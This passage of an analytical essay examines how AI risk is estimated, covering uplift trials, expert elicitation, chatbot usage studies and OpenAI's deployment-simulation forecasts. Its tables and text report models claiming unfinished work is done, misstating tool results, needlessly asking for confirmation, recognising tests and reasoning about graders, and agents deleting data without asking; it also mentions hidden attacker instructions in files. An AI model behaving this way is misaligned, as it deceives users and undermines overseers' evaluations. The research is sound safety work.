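They also fitted a statistical model to the results of all the tasks together, which they had not planned in advance. From this, they estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish them.

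If that ratio applied to the 1,000 actors in the invented example, their 20 successes a year without AI would become about 28, with a range from 15 to 52, so AI's effect could be anywhere from 5 fewer successes to 32 more. But the ratio may not apply to a different activity, and it doesn't even carry over simply from one task to several. Cubing 1.42 for three tasks gives nearly 2.9, whereas the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks together.

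The result also depends on who took part. Most participants were undergraduates paid by the hour. They had four hours of training in using language models and could work on the tasks only during the sessions. Their use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to compare. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

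Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next. A trained biologist might get more out of the same model, or might gain little because they could already do the work. A determined person with a year might also do better than a student with eight weeks of four-hour sessions. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and turned off the safety filters that screen models' answers.

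The trial used the leading models of mid-2025, and the models and people's skill in using them have changed since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. It is good evidence that the models of the time didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within two months, even though such models had scored higher than experts on biology benchmarks. The trial could not measure how many people would try to make a dangerous virus.

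### The case for elicited numbers, and the case against

Trials like this are expensive, and for some attackers they are impossible. Researchers can't, for example, recruit a state's best hackers and randomly assign some of them to work without AI. A trial also can't measure models that don't exist yet. Murray and colleagues argue that asking experts is the practical alternative, as it has been in estimating the risks of nuclear power plants.

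They also argue that writing down numbers makes disagreements easier to find. The pilot supports this, since a large difference in estimates was traced to two questions, whether puzzles resemble real criminal work and how well criminals use AI. Research on those questions could narrow the gap, while another set of puzzles would not. If someone later measures one of the factors, an analyst can replace that estimate and keep the rest, which isn't possible with a statement that AI "significantly" increases the risk.

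The objection is that the numbers look more exact than they are. The methodology paper raises the possibility of being 90% confident that a model with a given benchmark score will cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. That 90% would describe the beliefs of a few experts, or of one language model playing five experts, and running more simulations would only describe those beliefs more smoothly. The researchers acknowledge that agreement between two methods of estimation doesn't show that either is right. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and recommend them only for comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first.

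Even comparisons between scenarios need care, because a wrong number of attackers can change a scenario's rank. Still, a developer who releases a model because it gives "little uplift" has also assumed something about how many people will misuse it, without writing it down. Risk models are worth building because they make such assumptions explicit, provided that readers see the disagreement along with the result. For the hardest puzzle in the pilot, "38% or 72%, depending on how capable you think criminals are" is more informative than the average of 58%.

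Analysts could check some of the estimates against events. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and crime figures hardly change, something in the model is probably wrong. But cybercrime changes for many reasons at once, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate, and biological attacks are so rare that there is little data to check against. Murray and colleagues therefore want to register predictions before uplift trials begin. The laboratory trial shows why this is worth doing. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks. These predictions were nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group and more than five times the actual rate for the language-model group.

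## Why the use of a general-purpose system is hard to predict

Murray and colleagues could start from a named crime, but a developer who wants to estimate the total risk of a chatbot has to start from everything people might do with it. Bengio's first reason for distrusting such estimates is that the use of a general-purpose system is hard to predict. Generality makes use hard to predict in several ways, some of which matter much more than others.

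### Operational design domains and intended purposes

Self-driving cars also meet an endless variety of situations, but their developers limit that variety with an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is supposed to drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) explain that such a domain rests on people's understanding of how conditions vary and what the system can't handle, and that it shapes data collection, testing and deployment. Engineers have maps of the roads and records of the weather, and they can program the car to hand back control when it starts to snow.

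A domain lists possible scenarios, but as Zhao points out, a reliability estimate also needs an operational profile, which gives probabilities for the routes, weather, traffic and behaviour of drivers. The domain makes those probabilities much easier to find because it specifies what to count.

The EU AI Act relies on a similar idea for products. A product's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must assess the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Stettinger, in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, proposes a method that uses operational design domains to show that such systems comply with the Act.

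By contrast, the Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks and to be built into many other products. The provider must document the tasks it intends the model to perform, but "answering questions and writing text" would describe nearly any chatbot. If another firm turns the model into a tool for screening job applicants, that firm takes on the duties for a high-risk system because it chose the purpose. The Act thus assigns much of the assessment to whoever can describe the use. Developers of the most capable models must still assess large-scale ("systemic") risks across all uses.

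Before the EU adopted the Act, Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* for assessing each use separately. She objects that most AI audits examine a system's general properties without defining where it will operate. In her view, this has made evaluating the risk of general models "intractable", because they have so many applications and therefore so many risks. She compares AI with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

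Khlaaf's proposed domain for AI has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which a hazard arises, the protected characteristics of the people affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through the entries in each category, look for hazards that arise when the entries interact, and rate each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity.

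The number of combinations is a problem for this method too. Khlaaf lists 17 applications, 8 roles, 6 parts of the system, 19 characteristics and 7 assets, before subdivisions, and choosing one from each gives over 100,000 combinations. An assessor can skip most of them for any one product, but has to judge which ones matter. Her paper also doesn't cover the likelihood of a hazard, so the method organises the search for hazards but doesn't provide the probabilities needed to estimate risk.

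It also doesn't help much with an open chat window, which is intended for any question a user might ask. Hundreds of millions of people already use such products, so somebody has to estimate the risks, even if, as one could argue on her behalf, companies shouldn't sell a product that nobody can assess. "Intractable" is also too strong if most use falls into a few kinds, because an assessor could examine those one at a time.

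### Combinations, other firms and missing records

Even a short list of tasks produces many combinations once other details of use matter. Zhao's profile for a language model covers what users want, their languages and expertise, earlier conversations, types of document and the material the system retrieves. 24 kinds of task, 50 languages, three levels of expertise and ten types of document make 36,000 combinations, not counting differences in wording.

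An assessor may know how common each task and each language is without knowing how common each combination is. If 10% of messages are in Spanish and 10% are about health, Spanish health questions could make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of messages. If the system fails on 20% of those questions and 1% of everything else, its overall failure rate is somewhere between 1% and 2.9%. Better records can narrow this range, so for a developer who has the conversations, the main obstacle is cost.

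Use is harder for developers to predict when other firms build products on their models. The developer can see the requests these firms send through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, but often can't see what the product does with the answers. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through its API followed automation patterns, in which the model does a task with little human involvement, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat service. The same failure is more likely to cause harm if fewer people check the answers.

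These uses also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use its Claude models, that two kinds of API use at least doubled their share in three months. These were automated sales outreach, such as drafting emails to potential customers, and automated trading, including monitoring markets and proposing investments. The same error could have different consequences in each, since a wrong figure may only embarrass the sender of a sales email, but a trading program might act on one before anyone has read it.

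However, a firm with a narrow product, like the hospital with its dosing tool, usually knows roughly what its customers ask, even if the model's developer doesn't. Somebody could therefore assemble a reasonable profile of much of the API's use, but only with information from thousands of firms, many of which compete with each other.

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no records of use. Bengio reports growing efforts to let people run models on their own devices. A developer could rely on a usage profile from a similar model that runs on a company's servers, but some people download a model because they want privacy or fewer restrictions, so their requests may differ from those of ordinary chatbot users. Records can be missing for single-purpose systems too, but the maker of a downloadable spam filter at least knows that people use it to filter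 mail, even though it doesn't see that mail.

### How a new model changes its own use

Developers most need a risk estimate when they release something new, which is also when past use is the least reliable guide. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that the share of messages about images and other media spiked sharply in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities. The spike faded, but the share stayed higher than before. Over the year it grew from 2% to just over 7%, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* gives a figure of 7.8%. A usage profile from March 2025 would have given too little weight to the risks of generated images.

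How people use a model also depends on which others are available and what they cost. Anthropic's Opus models are its most capable and its most expensive per token. On paid Claude.ai accounts, users chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. The share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on these accounts, and by 2.8 points on the API, for every additional $10 in the hourly wage of people who normally do the task. If Anthropic made Opus cheaper, users would probably give it more easy tasks, and its average failure rate could fall without any change to the model.

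Safeguards also change how people use a model. When a developer makes a model refuse more requests, some people reword their requests, some give up and others switch to another company's model. The share of harmful requests in the developer's records may then fall, even though just as many people want the help. If the developer later relaxes the safeguard, those who gave up or left may come back, and a usage profile from the stricter period would have missed them.

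For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the profile depends even more directly on the model. Besides its users' messages, an agent receives inputs from the files it opens, the websites it visits and the programs it runs. The chance that its second input is y is:

P(y) = Σ P(x) × P(a | x) × P(y | a, x), summed over all first requests x and actions a

P(x) depends on the users, and P(y | a, x) depends on the files or websites that the agent finds. But P(a | x) is the probability that this particular agent takes action a after request x, so a new agent can face a different distribution of inputs even if its users make the same requests. For example, if two agents are asked to tidy a folder, one might read only the file names, while the other opens every file and finds instructions that an attacker has hidden in one.

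The June edition of the Economic Index suggests that much of an agent's work can follow from a single request (Anthropic, 2026). When people use Anthropic's chat service or Cowork, a product for longer tasks, to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. When they use Claude Code, its coding agent, to produce the same kind of output, the median session has one human prompt. Better data on what users ask for would still not describe most of the steps in such a session.

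Agents give the strongest support to Bengio's argument. Large samples can reduce uncertainty about combinations of languages and tasks, and firms can share records, but nobody can observe how a new agent's actions will shape its inputs until the agent exists and has something to act on.

### What usage studies have measured

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, drew a random sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a language model put each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers never saw the messages. They tested the model on public conversations that people had also labelled.

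Anthropic's early usage research used Clio, a system that sorts large numbers of conversations into thousands of topics. For the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, the company sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from its API over one week in February, and compared the results with those from November 2025.

| Service | Kind of use | Share at first date | Share at second date |
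|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2024 and a year later | Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| | Writing | 36% | 24% |
| | Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| | Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| | Images and other media | 2% | 7% |
| | Everything else (by subtraction) | 7% | 11% |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 and February 2026 | Personal | 35% | 42% |
| | Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| | Work (by subtraction) | 46% | 46% |

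About 19% of ChatGPT's messages would have to change category to turn its first mix of uses into its second. For Claude.ai, the figure is 7% of conversations over only three months. Anthropic attributes part of this change to an influx of more casual users, and part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays.

The same customers can also change how they use a system. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's shift away from work came mainly from existing users changing what they did, rather than from new users differing from old ones. The shift was fairly steady. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share in OpenAI's data kept falling through December 2025, and OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) describes the balance in early 2026 as in line with past trends. Extending the trend in mid-2025 would have predicted the direction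 correctly for at least another nine months.

The date of a sample can affect measured use as much as the long-term trend does. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously instead of for one week. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a larger change than the one between November and February. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These changes are predictable, so an assessor can allow for them once the records cover enough weeks.

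Usage profiles don't transfer easily between services. Chatterji and colleagues classified 4.2% of ChatGPT messages as computer programming, whereas an earlier Anthropic study found that programming made up about a third of work-related Claude conversations. Part of this gap arises because the first figure is a share of all messages and the second a share of work-related conversations, and part because the services have different users. Use also varies by country. Images and other media make up more than 10% of ChatGPT messages in Brazil and Colombia, and in France and Czechia the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

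Without records of actual use, people can badly misjudge what a system is used for. A study by Zao-Sanders, based on online forum posts and articles, concluded that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. But in the ChatGPT sample, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that the online posts were unrepresentative. This is plausible, because people are more likely to write about an AI companion than about using AI to correct an email.

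### What the studies leave out

The ChatGPT sample excludes people who gave their age as under 18, used the service without logging in, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. It also excludes deleted conversations, business and education accounts, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or users had closed. These exclusions protect privacy and do little harm to a study of economic value, but they are more serious for a risk estimate, because banned users presumably include many of the people who misused the system, and children may be more vulnerable to bad advice than adults.

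OpenAI now publishes regular updates, with messages up to September 2026, but these still cover only plans that individuals usually manage themselves. Anthropic's API figures leave out requests that go through other companies' cloud services. Its researchers acknowledge that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, now that many sessions consist of long tasks by agents. Claude Code splits one piece of work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks, so counting calls overstates the number of jobs.

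Broad categories hide details that affect risk. Practical guidance stayed at 29% of ChatGPT messages, but this topic includes tutoring, how-to advice, creative ideas and health. Questions about drug doses could have doubled while questions about knitting fell, without changing this share. The categories also describe what users seem to want, which the researchers can't observe directly, and don't show whether users act on the answers.

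Rare uses are especially hard to find. A use that occurs once in a million messages happens thousands of times a day at ChatGPT's volume, but has a one in three chance of not appearing in a sample of 1.1 million messages. Classification errors make this worse. If a classifier catches every case of a use that occurs once in 100,000 messages, but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 other messages, about 99% of its flags will be wrong.

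Privacy rules can hide small groups of users by design. In the part of the ChatGPT study that linked messages to occupations, the researchers could not see results for groups of fewer than 100 users. If 99 anaesthetists in the sample had relied on ChatGPT, the researchers could have seen them only as part of a larger group, such as medical professionals.

### When a stable mix is enough

The best reply to Bengio's argument about generality is that individual requests may be unpredictable, but with hundreds of millions of users, the shares of common requests can be stable or change slowly enough to track. Insurers can similarly predict roughly how many of their customers will crash next year without knowing which ones. Anthropic's finding that almost all the work tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in earlier samples supports this reply. The support is weaker than it seems, because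 Anthropic matches conversations to an existing list of tasks from American occupations, so a new use would often be recorded under the closest existing task.

The ChatGPT figures show that the average failure rate can stay nearly the same even when the mix of requests changes. As an illustration, the system might fail on 1% of writing requests, 4% of requests for information, 3% of those for practical guidance, 5% of those for technical help, 2% of those involving images and other media, and 1% of everything else. The average failure rate would then be 2.50% with the mix of July 2024 and 2.57% with the mix a year later. The increase in the share of requests for information, which fail more often than average, almost offsets the decrease in the share for technical help, which fail most often.

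The number of uses changed far more. ChatGPT's daily messages grew from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025. With those failure rates, failures would have risen from about 11 million to 68 million a day, almost entirely because people sent more messages. A share can even fall while the number of uses rises. Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total, but their number more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. An estimate of the total harm from bad advice at work would have been badly wrong if it had relied only on the share.

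A rough breakdown of uses by kind and a good count of them may be enough to estimate the risk of frequent, modest harms, such as clumsy translations, wrong answers to homework and code that doesn't run. This assumes that failure rates within each kind of use stay about the same. A developer can check the breakdown every month and correct the estimate before an error in it does much damage.

A change in the number of rare, severely harmful uses can greatly change expected harm and still be hard to detect. Suppose one use in 100 ends in a mistake that costs somebody $1, and one use in 10 million is an attempted fraud with a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss. Each adds one cent of expected harm per use. If the fraud attempts triple, the total doubles from two cents to four, although fraud still accounts for only 3 uses in 10 million. No topic's share of use would visibly change, and at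 the tripled rate a random sample of 1.1 million messages would have about a 28% chance of containing an attempt.

The same is true of help with weapons, and of an agent deleting a company's only copy of its records. A few unusual uses can account for most of the risk, and a stable mix of ordinary uses is no evidence that the unusual ones are stable. Generality matters most for these harms because a system that can do almost anything gives people with unusual aims more ways to use it.

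Some risks fall between these two groups. The 1.9% of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection amount to about 50 million a day, so a developer can easily collect a large sample of them. But the harm may depend on the small fraction that come from people in a crisis, and on how those people respond over weeks. The developer can use the usage study to choose which messages to examine, but would still need to study the users themselves.

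### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Bengio's second reason is that bias, toxicity and misinformation have no objective definition. This problem would remain even if a developer had a perfect record of use. If the developer drew 1,000 answers at random from all those a chatbot gave last year, one panel of reviewers might call 20 of them toxic and another 60. The estimated rate would be 2% or 6%, depending on the panel. Sampling a million answers would make both estimates more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

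Knowing who uses the system can still matter. Zhao cites PRISM, a dataset on how judgements of chatbots' answers vary between people and cultures, and notes that the people who judge a system's answers may not resemble those it serves. If one group of users finds 2% of answers offensive and another finds 6% offensive, the average is 3.2% when the first group makes up 70% of users and 4.8% when it makes up 30%.

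Averaging over users is a choice that people can reject. If an answer insults a minority that makes up 3% of users, and nobody else minds, a majority vote will label it harmless. A developer could instead count an answer as harmful if it seriously offends at least one group. This would give a much higher rate of harm from the same answers, and usage data can't show which rule is right.

Bias raises a further difficulty because it often can't be seen in a single answer. Suppose a screening tool considers 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified in one group and 20 in the other, and passes exactly the qualified ones. It makes no mistakes, but it passes one group two and a half times as often as the other. Two people who agree about how employers use the tool can still disagree about whether it is biased, if one defines bias as unequal error rates and the other as unequal pass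 rates.

This part of Bengio's argument is narrower than the part about unpredictable use, because he applies it only to some risks. It also doesn't support one of the conclusions he draws from it, that benchmarks can't capture the risks of using AI in new domains because test conditions always differ from real ones to some degree. That conclusion depends on uncertainty about use and would hold even if everyone agreed on what toxicity was. A difference between test and use also doesn't by itself make an estimate worthless. The operator of a spam filter tests it on last month's mail, and the estimate can still be useful.

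Developers can handle disputed definitions more openly than unknown uses. They can publish their instructions to reviewers, report results separately for different groups of reviewers, and state whether a refusal counts as a failure. Many now use language models as judges, which adds other errors. Zhao notes that such judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, or their own answers. If a developer changes the judge or the instructions between tests of two models, the measured toxicity rate may fall even though the answers are no better. Rescoring the old model's answers with the new judge or instructions would show how much of the fall came from the change in measurement.

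## Estimating failure rates from past conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot has a record of what people typed into the previous model. It can sample those conversations at random and have the next model answer them. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

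The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes everything after it, including the old model's answer.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
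4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, checks every answer for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast of that misbehaviour's prevalence.
5. After release, the developer runs the same grader on a sample of the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated answers for harassment, so the forecast is 10 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 15 per 100,000, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues divide the larger rate by the smaller, so a forecast of 15 when the real rate is 10 would also be off by a factor of 1.5.

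The sample replaces both distributions in Zhao's formula, so nobody has to list the tasks or guess how people phrase them, but the users in the sample were talking to the old model.

### Three forecasts from 1.3 million conversations

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. All used the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning (chain of thought) before answering. Four releases allow three forecasts, because each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model.

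The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also leaves out temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence about a hospital's product built on the API, or about people who upload their medical reports.

The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI disallows, such as help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't.

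The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strictest test, because the team fixed them before seeing the outcomes. It filed a first set with a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the measured rates. The main results come from this second set. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team ran the simulations long after the models had come out.

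This table gives the results for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 answers. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Misbehaviour | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 | Forecast off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
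| Claiming that unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Falsely claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
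| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
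| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all three releases. This is good accuracy for rates that range from about 2 to 320 per 100,000. It is also far better than the 50-fold average error of Jones and colleagues' forecasts for specific harmful sentences, although those events were much rarer. But the five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were all too low, which is the worse direction for safety.

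GPT-5.4 misstated tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly, making this one of its best forecasts. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

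### Rises and falls

Before a release, a developer may mostly want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

The 92% is 12 out of 13 cases, and the 54% is 7 out of 13. The cases come from nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, so some kinds appear more than once. Even if the 13 cases were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 92% would run from about 64% to nearly 100%. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% just after mentioning the 20 kinds, which makes the evidence look broader than it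 is.

The difficult prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, and OpenAI reports the results for each new model. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model produced extremist content on those prompts, so the results gave no direction of change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

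### Comparison with simpler forecasts

The simplest forecast of the size of the rates is that they will stay at GPT-5.2's measured values. The simulation was closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it did no better overall (p = 0.66). The overall test scores each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, so common kinds of misbehaviour affect the result most. The simulation's gain on misstated tool results roughly offset its loss on invented facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of its remaining deficit.

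Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. It was more accurate in only 3 of the other 9. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in those 11 categories, and a developer can't tell in advance which categories they will be. A sensible developer would compare the two forecasts and investigate where they disagree.

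The team converted scores on the difficult prompts into rates by fitting a line between earlier models' scores and their real rates. The simulation's predictions were closer to the measured rates than these estimates were for 6 of the 9 kinds of content that had a difficult-prompt score, including all 4 whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Difficult prompts can be misleading. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no help with non-violent crime on any of them, which led to an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. The measured rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

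The overall advantage over difficult prompts was barely significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat it as a confirmed prediction, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. Neither comparison was significant for the forecasts of 6 March, the only ones the team made before the release.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model normally runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also having GPT-5.4 answer a sample from its own later conversations. If the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations is 20 per 100,000, the rate from GPT-5.4's own conversations is 25 and the real rate is 50, then the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.25 and the flawed simulation for a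 factor of 2. (These are invented numbers. When the two errors point in opposite directions, they partly cancel.)

The flawed simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had perfectly reproduced the model's normal conditions, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that ran the model differently from ChatGPT, and has since fixed that software.

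That factor of 2.5 is also a rare measurement of how much assuming the wrong pattern of use can distort estimated failure rates for a real chatbot. The change in conversations over a few months, between two similar models, altered none of 20 failure rates by more than a factor of about 2.5. An error of that size may be tolerable in a rough risk estimate, since guesses about the number of attackers can be wrong by far more.

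Use also changes while a model is in service. For a typical category, a model's failure rate varied more from week to week than between releases. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model, rather than from users. Still, it suggests that developers should sample from the most recent conversations rather than from the whole period each earlier model was in use, as the team did.

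### Simulating tools

Reproducing normal conditions is hardest for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one task, and each result depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original conversation. Rebuilding all of them is often impossible. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems would be dangerous because it could leak data or delete files during the test.

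Williams and colleagues instead use another language model to simulate the result of each tool call. They give this simulator a record of the original task, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of real tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator can actually run many commands using the copy of the code.

The team tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 continued tasks that GPT-5.4 had done, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 tried to pick the real version over the simulated one. The judge picked wrong 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

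The team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so the 49.5% may partly reflect tuning to this judge. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time for that model (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026) and 42.6% for its successor (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A record of the original task also helps least when the new agent does something the old one didn't, which is when a developer most needs a realistic response.

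Some evidence suggests that the simulations of coding work predict real behaviour. They forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions than GPT-5.5 to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use.

In the simulation, the grader flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks for actions at least that serious, and 73 when Sol did the same tasks. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better on this kind of work, but OpenAI cautions that the comparison does not directly measure safety among outside customers.

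### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of some tests for misaligned behaviour.

Williams and colleagues compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, simulated ones, and several conventional tests in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. A monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

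| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The conventional tests were often recognizable from clues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations mostly lack these clues because real people wrote them. When the classifier mistook real conversations for tests, the users had often been trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

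This is the clearest advantage of the method, but the experiment tested GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues another model's conversation and might notice the difference in style. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative, because several different models had done the original tasks. But the judge was Sol, so that figure doesn't measure what Astra can recognise.

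OpenAI also compared the two models only on tasks where neither had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the improvement, at least when the model writes down its suspicions.

### Outside checks and WildChat

OpenAI ran the study on its own models with its own grader, and it had an interest in showing that its safety forecasts work. Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. However, OpenAI registered its hypotheses in advance, reported that the main one failed, and corrected a copying error that had favoured its method. These are good reasons to trust the account, but they don't replace an independent measurement.

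The fifth step, checking the forecasts after release, also depends on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI published simulation forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time of the GPT-5.6 system card it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. They sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) write new final answers. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour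 in these answers with the rates in ChatGPT.

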